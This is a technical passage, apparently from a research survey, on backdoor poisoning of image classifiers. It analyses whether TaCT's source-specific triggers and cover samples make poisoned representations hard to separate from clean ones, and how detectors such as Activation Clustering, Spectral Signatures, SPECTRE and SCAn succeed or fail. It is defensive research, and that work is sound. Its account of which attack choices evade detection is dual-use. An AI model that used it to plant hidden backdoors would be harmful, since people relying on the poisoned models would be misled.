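Gu and colleagues provide evidence against full collapse. In a collapsed network, assigning each training sample to the class with the nearest mean gives the same label as the network itself. On GTSRB, the average share of samples per class for which the two labels differed was 0% for a clean network, 1.7% with 5% of the data poisoned, and 16.8% with 20% poisoned. Each of the 43 classes can add at most 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points, to this average. A split in the target class could therefore account for all of the 1.7%, but the 16.8% must involve at least eight classes,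 which looks more like a general disturbance than a signal specific to the target class.

In the same study's CIFAR-10 networks, the mean representation of the target class was consistently shorter than those of the other classes. Averaging two separate groups would produce a shorter mean, but if the target class had split widely, the spread within classes should also have changed significantly, and it did not. Separation at the last hidden layer is therefore common, but using a shortcut does not necessarily cause it.

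### What cover samples rule out

Cover samples carry the sticker but keep their correct labels, so the model can't fit them by learning that the sticker alone determines the label. Tang and colleagues found that the sticker rarely caused signs outside the source class to be misclassified as the target, which shows that the predicted label comes to depend on the sign's class as well as the sticker.

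The model could combine the two in more than one way, however. The sticker might add a moderate amount to the speed-limit score, enough to change the prediction for a stop sign but not for a yield sign. Or an earlier layer might detect the combination of sticker and stop sign, and send a strong signal to the last layer only when it finds both. The outputs could be identical, but in the second case every poisoned sample would carry a strong signal that no clean sample has, as under a source-agnostic backdoor, and the separation need not shrink at all. The argument therefore holds only if the model does something like the first.

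The detector ABS assumes that a single neuron is responsible for a backdoor. Tang and colleagues ran it on 320 CIFAR-10 networks with TaCT backdoors and 320 clean ones. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the backdoored networks, ABS wrongly flagged 64.3% of the clean ones, although it did well against conventional backdoors. They suggest that under TaCT several neurons respond to the trigger and that features of the source class contribute to the response. The result is evidence against a single neuron that detects the sticker and stop sign together. But ABS would also miss a strong signal spread over many neurons, so the result doesn't show how strong the signal is.

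Qi and colleagues argue that correctly labelled triggered samples counteract both of the causes they propose for the separation between poisoned and clean representations. If the trigger signal dominated, the network would misclassify these samples, and a rule based on the trigger alone can't fit them. The network must therefore use a more balanced mixture of the trigger and the image's other features.

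Their attack differs from TaCT in choosing at random which triggered images keep their correct labels. Two stickered yield signs can therefore have different labels, and no rule about classes fits the data, so the network has to rely on details of individual images. Under TaCT, it only needs to learn one condition besides the trigger, that the sign is a stop sign. The random labels probably mix the trigger with other features more thoroughly, so evidence from their attack does not automatically apply to TaCT.

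### A toy model

The following toy model is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. There are ten classes. The clean representation of class $k$ is 1 on axis $k$ and 0 on the others, and the score of class $k$ is the coordinate on axis $k$. The trigger adds one fixed vector $v$ to every representation. The correct or intended class must score at least 0.5 higher than every other class, and $v$ is the shortest vector that achieves this.

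A source-agnostic trigger must make the target score higher than every other class $k$ on that class's own images. This requires $v_t \ge 1 + v_k + 0.5$, or $v_t - v_k \ge 1.5$, for all nine classes. Minimising $v_t^2 + 9(v_t - 1.5)^2$ gives $v_t = 1.35$ and $v_k = -0.15$.

For a source-specific trigger with source class $s$ ("stop"), the target must lead "stop" on a triggered stop sign, so $v_t - v_s \ge 1.5$. It must also lead each of the other eight classes there, so $v_t - v_k \ge 0.5$. On a triggered yield sign, "yield" must lead the target, so $1 + v_k - v_t \ge 0.5$. The last two conditions together require $v_t - v_k = 0.5$. Minimising $v_t^2 + (v_t - 1.5)^2 + 8(v_t - 0.5)^2$ gives $v_t = 0.55$, so $v_s = -0.95$ and $v_k = 0.05$.

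| Trigger | Added to target | Added to source | Added to each other class | Distance from a triggered source sample to the clean target point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-agnostic | +1.35 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 1.01 |
| Source-specific | +0.55 | −0.95 | +0.05 | 0.47 |

If the samples vary around these points with a standard deviation of 0.3 along the line joining the two groups, the groups are 3.4 standard deviations apart under the source-agnostic trigger and 1.6 under the source-specific one. Two normally distributed groups of equal size show two peaks only when more than 2 standard deviations apart, so a histogram along the line would have two peaks in the first case and one broad hump in the second. The best threshold would misplace 4.6% of the samples in the first case and 21.5% in the second. Groups of equal size are plausible, since Tang and colleagues usually added 800 poisoned images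 to GTSRB, where a class has about 900 images on average.

In the toy model, cover samples reduce the separation between poisoned and clean representations but don't eliminate it. A threshold can still put 78.5% of samples on the correct side. The poisoned class would also have about 60% more variance than a clean class along the line joining the two groups. A defender who knew the usual variance could notice the excess even though the histogram has only one peak.

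The gap narrows for a slightly different reason than the one in the argument. Under the source-agnostic trigger, a stickered stop sign keeps a stop score of 0.85, which accounts for about 70% of the squared distance to the clean target point. The surplus on the target axis accounts for only 12%. The poisoned samples stand out mostly because they still look like stop signs. The source-specific trigger can no longer simply raise the target's score, so it has to cancel the evidence for "stop", and this brings the groups closer together.

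The comparison also assumes that, without cover samples, the network would learn the shortcut, a trigger that works on every class. Suppose all the poisoned samples are stop signs and there are no cover samples. The shortest vector that fits the data then adds 0.75 to the target and subtracts 0.75 from the source. The distance between the groups is 0.35, and triggered yield signs are still classified as "yield". The shortest vector is therefore already source-specific, and adding cover samples would move the groups slightly further apart, from 0.35 to 0.47. Cover samples bring the groups closer only if the network would otherwise have learned the shortcut. The real one-class backdoor was somewhere between source-specific and working on every class.

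The largest simplification is the assumption that the trigger adds a fixed vector to the representation. In real networks it need not. Abad and colleagues let the shift vary by image and expect most shifts to point in roughly the same direction as the average shift. Their experiments support this for source-agnostic triggers but did not include source-specific ones. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) instead models the trigger as setting some features to fixed values and leaving the others unchanged.

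In the toy model, a source-agnostic trigger could set the target score to 1.5, which puts the triggered image at a distance of 1.12 from the clean target point. A source-specific trigger could set the target score to 0.5 and the source score to 0, which still narrows the distance to 0.5. But a trigger that set all ten scores could place every triggered image exactly on the clean target point, leaving no gap to narrow.

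The prediction would fail in the other direction if an earlier layer recognised the combination of sticker and stop sign. That layer could add the source-agnostic vector to stickered stop signs and nothing to stickered yield signs. The backdoor would then be perfectly source-specific, but the distance would still be 1.01.

### Whether the groups really draw closer

Tang and colleagues compared two poisoned GTSRB networks, one trained with cover samples and one without, by plotting each network's representations in the target class along their first two principal components. The clean and poisoned images formed separate groups in the network trained without cover samples but mixed together in the other. This comparison is the paper's main direct evidence that cover samples change the representations.

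A plot of the first two principal components can hide a gap between groups, because it shows the directions with the most variation, which need not be the ones that best separate the groups. In the toy model with equal groups, the standard deviation along the line joining the groups, including the gap, is 0.59 for the source-agnostic trigger and 0.38 for the source-specific one. If ordinary variation in lighting and angle has a standard deviation of 0.45 in two other directions, the plot will show the source-agnostic gap but not the source-specific one.

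The hidden gap could even be wide. If the standard deviation within each group along the joining line were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the source-specific groups would be 4.7 standard deviations apart, and a threshold would misplace fewer than 1% of the samples. The plot would still leave out the gap because the same two directions would have more variation. The mingling in the plot shows that the difference between clean and poisoned images is no longer among the largest sources of variation in the class, but the groups may still be separable.

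Tang and colleagues also varied the size and position of the trigger in several TaCT attacks on GTSRB and plotted the results in the same way. The groups were most mixed when the trigger was small and in the centre of the image. Most GTSRB photographs have the sign in the centre, so a central trigger covers part of the sign, which probably makes it harder for the network to represent the two separately. All of these attacks used cover samples, so the plots do not show how much the cover samples contribute. But Tang and colleagues note that without cover samples even the small, central trigger did not get past the earlier defences, which suggests that size and position are not enough on their own.

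Qi and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using a trigger blended faintly into CIFAR-10 images. SPECTRE, a detector that looks for unusual directions within a class, removed 96.4% of the poisoned samples from the plain attack. When they added correctly labelled triggered samples and changed nothing else, it removed 28.0%. In another version, with weaker and more varied triggers during training, they kept 150 poisoned samples and changed only the number of correctly labelled triggered ones. SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned samples with no correctly labelled triggered samples, 37.1% with 100, and none with 200.

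The attack success rate also fell, from 89.0% to 74.1% in the second version. This suggests that the trigger signal weakened and that the extra samples did not merely confuse the detector. With around 1,000 poisoned samples, however, the attack became much easier to detect again, which the paper attributes to the network learning a strong trigger signal despite the correctly labelled samples. Of the evidence for a weaker signal, this comes closest to an experiment that changes one thing at a time, although a detector's removal rate measures only indirectly how far apart the groups are.

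The most serious evidence against the claim for TaCT comes from the same paper. When Qi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with standard data augmentation (random cropping and flipping), the clean and TaCT-poisoned samples remained visibly separate, and SPECTRE removed every poisoned sample. There were as many cover samples as poisoned ones, so a shortage of cover samples probably does not explain the separation. More likely, the network can learn "a sticker on a stop sign" as a new shortcut because it is a simple rule, whereas random labels give it no such rule to learn.

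### Whether cover samples leave a trace

If the trigger changes the representation of every image it appears on, cover samples should look unusual within their own classes. In the toy model, a stickered yield sign lies 1.11 from the clean yield signs, which is the full length of the trigger vector, or 3.7 standard deviations. The poisoned samples are less than half as far from the clean target point. A defender would then find the cover classes more easily than the target class.

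SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues propose, tests whether the representations in each class are better described as one group or two. Its false positive rates suggest, though only indirectly, that it rarely flags cover classes. In their GTSRB attacks, two of the 42 non-target classes were cover classes, so flagging every cover class would have produced a false positive rate of at least 4.8%. The actual rate was 0.15% with the threshold set to catch 95% of target classes. Even if every false positive was a cover class, SCAn flagged only about 3% of the cover classes. On CIFAR-10, three of the nine non-target classes were cover classes, and the false positive rate was zero.

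The cover classes could still show a fainter trace. Each contained fewer triggered images than the target class, about 200 against 800 on GTSRB if the two cover classes had equal shares. SCAn judges each class relative to the others. Qi and colleagues state that the correctly labelled triggered samples in their attack "do not induce latent separation", but they give no measurement to support this. Plotting the representations in a known cover class, with the cover samples marked, would be a simple check.

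If the representations of cover samples stay close to those of clean images in their classes, the trigger must move some classes much more than others, and the toy model is wrong to use a fixed vector. This would happen in a network that detects the trigger and the source class together and barely responds to the trigger in other classes. Poisoned samples could still have a strong signal of their own in such a network. If cover samples don't stand out in their classes, that is therefore, if anything, a reason to doubt that they bring the poisoned and clean samples in the target class much closer.

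## What it means to call the samples inseparable

Tang and colleagues describe the representations of TaCT's poisoned samples as "less distinguishable" from clean ones in one passage, "almost indistinguishable" in another and "indistinguishable" in a third. Such words can express at least four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **Overlap in a plot.** The two groups overlap when someone projects them onto two dimensions.
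- **Failure of a method.** A particular clustering algorithm doesn't recover the two groups.
- **No linear boundary.** No flat boundary divides the groups, even if the person drawing it knows which samples are poisoned.
- **Identical distributions.** No statistical test can tell the groups apart.

If the representations of poisoned and clean samples had identical distributions, no detector that relies on those representations could separate the samples better than chance. An overlapping plot or a failed clustering run doesn't show that the distributions are identical, so a better detector might still separate them.

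The two strongest claims need some care because a linear boundary always exists when there are enough dimensions. MobileNet-V2, for example, represents each image as 1,280 numbers, and a GTSRB class has about 900 images. A linear boundary can then divide the class in almost any way, even into random groups, so a fair test has to use samples that weren't used to fit the boundary.

A statistical test can also detect a difference between clean and poisoned samples when individual samples can't be sorted reliably. Suppose 900 clean and 800 poisoned samples differ on average by half a standard deviation along one direction. The best threshold along that direction misclassifies 40% of them, but the gap between the two averages is about ten times its standard error. A test that uses the true labels would therefore detect the difference easily, even though the threshold is too inaccurate to clean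 the dataset.

### A gap that a plot and a clustering algorithm both miss

Suppose the "speed limit" class contains 400 clean and 400 poisoned images, and the network represents each image as three numbers. The first is 5 for a bright photograph and −5 for a dim one. The second is 5 for a close-up and −5 for a distant shot. The third is 0 for a clean image and 1 for a poisoned one. The clean and poisoned groups each have 100 images for each combination of brightness and distance.

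The first two numbers each have a variance of 25, and the third has a variance of 0.25. A plot along the two directions of greatest variation therefore leaves out the third number, and every poisoned image lands exactly on a clean one.

2-means clustering looks for the two groups with the smallest average squared distance to their centres. This distance is 25.25 when bright images are split from dim ones and 50 when clean images are split from poisoned ones, so the algorithm separates bright from dim, which is unrelated to the attack. The silhouette score is also higher for the wrong split (about 0.56) than for the right one (about 0.03). But the rule "poisoned if the third number exceeds 0.5" classifies every image correctly.

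Something similar happens with real data. *SCR* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) studied a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 whose poisoned images overlapped with clean ones in a plot of the first two principal components. Given the target class and the number of poisoned images, the SPECTRE defense still detected 97.0% of the poisoned images, with a false positive rate that rounds to zero.

A detector can fail even when it separates the two groups, if it mistakes one for the other. In a CIFAR-100 test by Yang and colleagues, a source-agnostic attack with a blended trigger put 500 poisoned images into a class with about 500 clean ones. SPECTRE flagged 20.2% of the poisoned images, well below chance, and its false positive rate implies that it also flagged about 400 of the clean ones. Swapping its labels would have classified about 80% of each group correctly, so the groups were largely separable.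 SPECTRE is designed to flag a minority of unusual samples, but here the poisoned images made up about half the class.

Two groups of samples can also have different distributions when no linear boundary separates them. For example, if clean samples lie at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and poisoned samples at (0, 3) and (0, −3), no straight line divides the groups, but comparing the absolute values of the two coordinates does. *PiDAn* (2022) describes a similar geometry in real networks. Its clean and poisoned representations had similar correlations with the direction of greatest variation, so a detector using that direction could not separate them well. But the paper models the two groups as lying approximately on different linear subspaces, like two lines that cross, and builds its detector on that difference.

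### What the original experiments support

Tang and colleagues show that the samples overlap in a plot, and they limit this result to a "2-dimensional PCA view" when they introduce it. The plot comes from GTSRB and a small network with six convolutional and two dense layers.

Several detection methods failed against TaCT. Activation Clustering, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, reduces each representation to ten numbers and then runs 2-means. The silhouette scores it gave the target class were not clearly different from those of other classes. Standard outlier-detection methods based on nearest neighbours, k-means and principal components also produced many false alarms.

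These failures don't necessarily extend to other methods, even closely related ones. Spectral Signatures scores samples by how far they lie along a class's main direction of variation. Tang and colleagues call it a special version of Activation Clustering and say that it doesn't work against TaCT, but they leave out the results for lack of space. When Qi and colleagues tested both methods against TaCT on GTSRB, Activation Clustering removed none of the poisoned samples, while Spectral Signatures removed 97.5% of them, along with 17.8% of the clean samples.

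The distributions are not identical, because SCAn detects a difference between them. On GTSRB, it detected 99% of the target classes with a false positive rate of 0.15%. Tang and colleagues also tested deeper networks on two much larger datasets, one of general objects and one of faces, and report that the target class scored orders of magnitude higher than clean classes.

SCAn's success also counts against the claim that no linear boundary exists. The method assumes that clean and poisoned samples vary in the same way around their two centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Under that assumption the best boundary is flat, and SCAn puts a representation $r$ in the second group when

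$$v\cdot r \ge \tau, \qquad v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2),$$

with the sign of $v$ chosen so that it points towards that group. Here $\tau$ is a threshold and $S_\varepsilon$ describes the ordinary variation within a class, which SCAn estimates from clean images. Multiplying by $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which images of one class normally vary little. In the three-number example, it would make a difference of 1 in the third number count for far more than a difference of 10 in brightness.

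The online version of SCAn applies this kind of boundary to single images. When it caught 95% of triggered images, it wrongly flagged 0.32% of clean images on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10. Most of the clean images tested came from classes other than the target, which makes the task look easier than it is. If the clean images came evenly from all classes and every false alarm was in the target class, SCAn would have flagged about 14% of that class's clean images on GTSRB and 5% on CIFAR-10. Even under these pessimistic assumptions, a linear boundary separates triggered images from the target class's clean images fairly well.

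### The objection from Qi and colleagues

Qi and colleagues accept that TaCT can reduce the separation between poisoned and clean samples, but dispute that it removes the separation entirely. They cite SCAn's success against TaCT and the gap that remained in their own CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained with data augmentation. Their evidence for the gap is a t-SNE plot.

Their plot and the earlier one from GTSRB could both be accurate, even for the same network. In the three-number example, a principal-component plot shows four clumps, each containing clean and poisoned images. But each image's nearest neighbours are of the same kind, clean or poisoned, and t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together, so it would tend to show eight separate clumps. The two papers also used different datasets and networks. On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20 used by Qi and colleagues was 92.0% accurate, compared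 with 84.9% for the small network used by Tang and colleagues.

Qi and colleagues show no matching plot of TaCT without augmentation, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from augmentation. For their detector tests, they trained networks with and without it, having noticed that augmentation "may affect defense results significantly", and reported whichever result was better for the defender. SPECTRE's complete removal of TaCT's poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 is therefore the better of two results, and they don't report how far apart the two were.

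Augmentation could increase the separation. Random cropping and flipping change each image each time it appears in training, which makes individual poisoned images harder to memorise and may lead the network to learn a general rule about stickers on stop signs. A strong feature for that combination would separate the poisoned samples from the others. But augmentation also moves or distorts the trigger, which could weaken the feature. Training pairs of networks that differ only in augmentation would show which effect is larger.

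### Silhouette scores for different attacks

Qi and colleagues compared attacks by calculating silhouette scores for the target class on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned samples, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 99.9% | 0.474 |
| Dynamic (trigger varies with the image) | 97.5% | 0.436 |
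| Clean-label attack | 93.6% | 0.396 |
| ISSBA (invisible, sample-specific trigger) | 95.3% | 0.393 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 0.287 |
| Plain blended trigger | 89.0% | 0.261 |

TaCT has the second-lowest score in the table, which fits the argument that a source-specific backdoor reduces separation. But the plain blended trigger, which is source-agnostic and uses no cover samples, has the lowest score, so a backdoor doesn't need to be source-specific to score low. A source restriction also isn't the most effective way to lower the score, since attacks that keep correct labels on triggered samples drawn from all classes scored about 0.09 to 0.11.

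These scores are not comparable with the cut-off of 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggested. That cut-off applies to groups found by a clustering algorithm, while Qi and colleagues calculated their scores from the true labels, which a defender doesn't have. With 150 poisoned samples in a class of 5,000 clean ones, clean samples make up about 97% of those averaged in the score. A score of 0.287 means that a typical clean image is, on average, about 1.4 times as far from a poisoned image as from another clean one. For BadNets the ratio is about 1.9, and for a score of 0.09 it is 1.1.

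A silhouette score doesn't show whether a linear boundary exists. The three-number example has a perfect boundary but a score of only 0.03. Conversely, if the poisoned samples were scattered widely around the same centre as the clean ones, most clean samples would have positive scores even though no linear boundary could separate the groups.

A more direct check is to train a linear classifier on the true labels and see how well it separates the groups. Qi and colleagues did this for conventional attacks and their own, though apparently not for TaCT. Their attacks brought the groups much closer together, but some difference remained.

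Part of that difference could come from fitting the boundary to these samples. ResNet-20's representations have 64 dimensions, so even if 150 "poisoned" samples and 5,000 clean ones came from the same normal distribution, the direction that best divided them would put their averages about 0.66 standard deviations apart. Checking the boundary on new samples would remove this effect.

### A source class or correctly labelled samples

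The silhouette scores can't show how much the source restriction contributes, because the attacks also differ in their triggers. BadNets and TaCT used different patches, while the blended attack used a faint pattern. TaCT's training data also had 300 triggered images, including 150 cover samples, while the plain attacks had 150. The drop from 0.474 for BadNets to 0.287 for TaCT could come from the source restriction, the cover samples, the patch or some combination.

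Using fewer poisoned samples did not hide TaCT on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues tested the attack with 50, 100 and 150 poisoned samples, and SPECTRE removed all of them each time. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 93.9% to 96.9% of the time, so the samples were easy to remove even though the backdoor had formed.

In a closer comparison from the same set of tests, Qi and colleagues gave TaCT the same triggers as one of their own attacks and the same ratio of correctly labelled triggered samples to poisoned ones. The main remaining difference was that the labels of triggered samples depended on the class in TaCT and were random in the other attack. SPECTRE removed between 90.0% and 99.3% of TaCT's poisoned samples, but at most 6.0% of those from the other attack.

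Correctly labelled triggered samples may therefore matter more than the restriction to a source class. But TaCT has them too, so having them is not enough. They also seem to need to come from the same classes as the poisoned samples. Otherwise, the network can still learn the simple rule about stickers on stop signs.

This explanation fits the results better than the idea that complicating the trigger rule in any way brings the groups together. The evidence comes from one dataset and one detector, though, and a detector's removal rate is only an indirect measure of separation. The comparison also doesn't include a version of TaCT without cover samples, so it can't show whether the cover samples reduced the separation.

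### Why studies reach different results

The main measurements of TaCT come from quite different settings:

| Study and dataset | Network | Poisoned and cover images | Clean images per class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, GTSRB | Small, 8 layers | 800 and 400 | about 900 | Groups overlap in plot; SCAn finds target class |
| Tang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Small, 8 layers | 1,000 and 1,500 | 5,000 | SCAn finds target class |
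| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 150 and 150 | 5,000 | Groups apart in plot; SPECTRE removes 100% |
| Qi and colleagues, GTSRB | ResNet-20 | about 120 and 120 | about 900 | SPECTRE and SCAn remove none |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1,000 and 1,500 | 5,000 | SPECTRE finds 91.8%; SCAn misses the class |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 250 and 375 | 500 | SPECTRE finds 85.2%; SCAn misses the class |
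| Yang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 200 and 300 | 500 | SPECTRE finds 89.0%; SCAn misses the class |

In their tests, Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. A real defender wouldn't know either, but this makes the results more useful for judging separation, because the detector can't fail by searching the wrong class. Its false positive rates imply that it flagged only about 2%, 7% and 4% of the target class's clean images on the three datasets. These are the newest measurements here, and they show that most of TaCT's poisoned samples can still be distinguished from clean ones in a modern network.

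SCR, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, compares each image with combinations of known clean images from its class. It caught at least 99.8% of TaCT's poisoned samples on every dataset, but this is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because SCR may also have flagged most of the clean images in the target class. On CIFAR-100, its false positive rate was 0.98%, or about 490 clean images. Each class has only 500, so if the false positives were all in the target class, SCR flagged nearly every image there. On CIFAR-10, the same assumption means that it flagged about 58% of the target class. The false positives may instead have been spread across several classes, as they must have been on Tiny ImageNet, where they outnumber the clean images in a single class.

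More poisoned samples usually make the groups easier to find. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poisoned samples from 150 to 300 in the plain blended attack, the share removed rose from 0% to 85.3% for Activation Clustering and from 0% to 94.7% for SCAn. The poisoning rate might also explain why SCAn found TaCT on GTSRB with 800 poisoned images and missed it with about 120. A low rate can't explain the overlap in the original plot, because that class was heavily poisoned. SPECTRE's reversed result on CIFAR-100 shows that the poisoned share of the class matters as well as the number of poisoned samples.

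GTSRB seems harder for detectors than CIFAR-10, and not only under TaCT. With 0.3% of the GTSRB data poisoned, SPECTRE also removed none of the poisoned samples from the plain blended attack or from Dynamic. SPECTRE removes samples only from the class it ranks as most suspicious, so it may have removed none because it selected the wrong class, not because the poisoned and clean samples in the target class coincide. GTSRB has more classes than CIFAR-10, but it also has fewer images per class, and they are spread very unevenly among the classes. None of these experiments varied the number of classes alone.

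SCAn found TaCT's target class on CIFAR-10 in the small network but missed it in ResNet-18, though both tests used the same numbers of poisoned and cover images. The difference may be due to the network or to the number of clean images available. Tang and colleagues gave SCAn 1,000 clean images, while Yang and colleagues gave their detectors 30 per class, or 300 in total. SCAn also missed an ordinary BadNets attack in the same ResNet-18 tests, so its failure on TaCT need not be due to the backdoor being source-specific.

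**Trigger.** The size and position of the patch changed the amount of mixing in the TaCT plots on GTSRB. A useful measure for such comparisons is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top S^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)},$$

which expresses the gap between two groups in units of their ordinary variation, described by $S$. For two normally distributed groups of equal size with the same variation, $D$ determines how many samples the best boundary misplaces: about 31% at $D=1$, 16% at $D=2$ and 2% at $D=4$. Tang and colleagues calculated this distance for the different patches, but only under TaCT. Measuring it for the same patch with and without cover samples would show their effect much more directly than comparing silhouette scores from attacks with different triggers.

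Two groups of samples can overlap at one layer and separate at another, as *FLARE* found for patch triggers. The choice of features can also matter when a detector combines several layers. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes each sample by how its nearness to other samples of its predicted class changes from layer to layer. For attacks that include correctly labelled triggered samples, its t-SNE plots show malicious and clean samples mixed together under an earlier version of these features. The two groups are better separated when the features use class labels and give more weight to informative layers.

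## Detectors that look for clusters or unusual directions within a class

A gap between poisoned and clean representations is useful only if a defender can find it without knowing which samples are poisoned. In Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the representations of every image with one label, such as "speed limit", and looks for a second population among them. None of these methods needs a clean reference set. They differ in how wide the gap must be, and in which direction, for them to detect it.

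### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reduce each last-hidden-layer representation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well. The 2-means algorithm then splits each class into two groups, and the defender tests whether the split reveals poisoned samples.

One test compares the sizes of the groups. In their experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Another test uses the silhouette score. They recommend a third, exclusionary reclassification, in which the defender trains a new network without one of the groups and uses it to classify the images left out. The new network should label most clean speed-limit signs "speed limit", but it should label most stickered stop signs "stop"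 because it has never seen one with the wrong label.

This test scores each group by dividing the number of its images classified under their dataset label by the number classified under the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poison. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, a much wider margin than with silhouette scores. The test also identifies the source class, but it requires another training run for each suspicious group.

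All three tests depend on 2-means separating poisoned samples from clean ones. Suppose it instead separates bright photographs from dim ones, and half the stickered stop signs fall into each group. The groups are then about the same size, and the silhouette score measures differences in lighting. Exclusionary reclassification also fails, because the new network learns the backdoor from the poisoned samples in the other group. It then classifies the excluded stop signs as "speed limit", so the excluded group looks clean.

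A short calculation shows when 2-means will find the poison. The algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance from the samples to their group's centre. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and lies at a distance $d$ from the clean centre, separating it reduces this average by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$. Cutting ordinary, normally distributed variation in half reduces it by about $0.64\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along the class's widest direction. If the gap lies in some other direction, and leaving aside the reduction to ten numbers, the right split wins only if

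$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2 > 0.64\,\sigma^2.$$

For Activation Clustering to separate poisoned from clean samples, the gap $d$ between them has to exceed about 2.2 standard deviations at 15% poison, and 4.7 with 150 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones. The method therefore assumes that poisoning causes a bigger difference within the class than lighting, angle or anything else. Source-specific poisoning makes this assumption less likely to hold if it reduces $d$.

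However, a backdoor that depends on the source class doesn't always make $d$ too small. Chen and colleagues tested Activation Clustering on handwritten digits with a trigger that made the network label each digit as the next one. Because the same trigger leads to ten different labels, the network has to combine it with features of the digit. The method still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% average accuracy.

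Their explanation is that a poisoned image still looks mostly like its source class, which the network has to keep apart from the target class to classify ordinary images. This explanation does not involve trigger dominance. Digits are easy to classify, and at least 10% of each class was poisoned, so the result may not hold for traffic signs. But it is a counterexample to the idea that poisoned samples must mix with clean ones whenever the network combines the trigger with source features.

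### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the two-way split with a ranking. For each class, the defender computes the mean representation $\bar r$ and finds the direction $v$, a vector of length one, along which the representations vary most. Each sample then gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the samples with the highest scores from every class and retrains the network from scratch. The number to remove from each class is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisoned samples. The method does not test whether a class is poisoned, so it discards images even from a clean dataset.

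The covariance of a poisoned class shows why $v$ might point towards the poison. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the clean and poisoned means, and let $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ be the covariances of the clean and poisoned samples. The covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The last term adds variance only along the line joining the two means. If this term is large enough, that line becomes the direction of greatest variance.

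In a CIFAR-10 network that Tran and colleagues trained with poisoned planes labelled as birds, the poisoned images seem to have added a new widest direction to the bird class's representations. The spread along the three widest directions was 1,194, 1,116 and 968 for the clean birds alone, and 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 with the poisoned planes included. The second and third values with the poison are close to the first and second without it, as if the original directions had each moved down one place.

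They also prove that the method works when

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. "Works" means that some cut-off along $v$ puts less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side. With 10% poison, the condition requires a gap of 7.7 standard deviations, and with 150 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones it requires about 14. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they made no effort to find the best constant. In many of their experiments, the method removed every poisoned image.

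Spectral Signatures assumes that the network amplifies the trigger in its representations because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the target label. Cover samples make the trigger much weaker evidence. The variance added by the poison grows with the square of the distance between the clean and poisoned means, so even a moderate reduction in that distance matters. In the earlier ten-class toy model, the distance was 1.01 for a source-agnostic trigger and 0.47 for a source-specific one, which reduces the added variance from 0.092 to 0.020 with 10% poison.

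The score also relies on poisoned samples lying at the edges of the class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests Spectral Signatures on a different attack, whose poisoned images have no visible trigger and are correctly labelled. It reports that Spectral Signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests, even when the defender knew which class to search. The defender flagged 135 of 800 images, so a random choice would have found about 17. The poisoned images must therefore have been closer to the middle of the class, along the direction $v$, than most clean ones.

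### SPECTRE

The direction in which a class varies most may have nothing to do with poison. SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures variation relative to clean samples. The defender estimates the covariance of the clean samples, rescales the representations so that clean variation is the same in every direction, and then scores samples by how far they lie along directions where the variation is still unusual.

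Suppose the network represents each speed-limit sign as two numbers. Among clean images, the variance is 4 on axis one and 0.04 on axis two. The attacker poisons 10% of the class, which shifts those samples by 1 on axis two. By the covariance formula, the variance on axis two becomes $0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1^2 = 0.13$. Axis one still has far more variance, so Spectral Signatures scores the samples along axis one, where poisoned and clean samples look the same. If the class has 1,000 images and the defender removes 150, that removes about 15 of the 100 poisoned ones, the same as in a random draw.

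Dividing each variance by its clean value gives 1 for axis one and 3.25 for axis two, so the direction of the poison now stands out. The shift of 1 equals five clean standard deviations on that axis, so if the variation is normally distributed, removing the 150 highest-scoring images eliminates about 99 of the 100 poisoned ones.

The defender doesn't know which samples are clean. Rescaling by the variance of the whole class would divide 4 by 4 and 0.13 by 0.13, so neither axis would stand out. SPECTRE therefore needs a robust estimate of the clean variance, one that a minority of unusual samples can't change much.

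The distance between the lower and upper quartiles is a robust measure of spread along a single axis. The poisoned samples in the example all lie in the top part of axis two and move the upper quartile only slightly. Converting the distance between quartiles into a variance gives about 0.053, much closer to the clean value of 0.04 than to 0.13. SPECTRE applies the same principle to a whole covariance matrix, which is harder to estimate.

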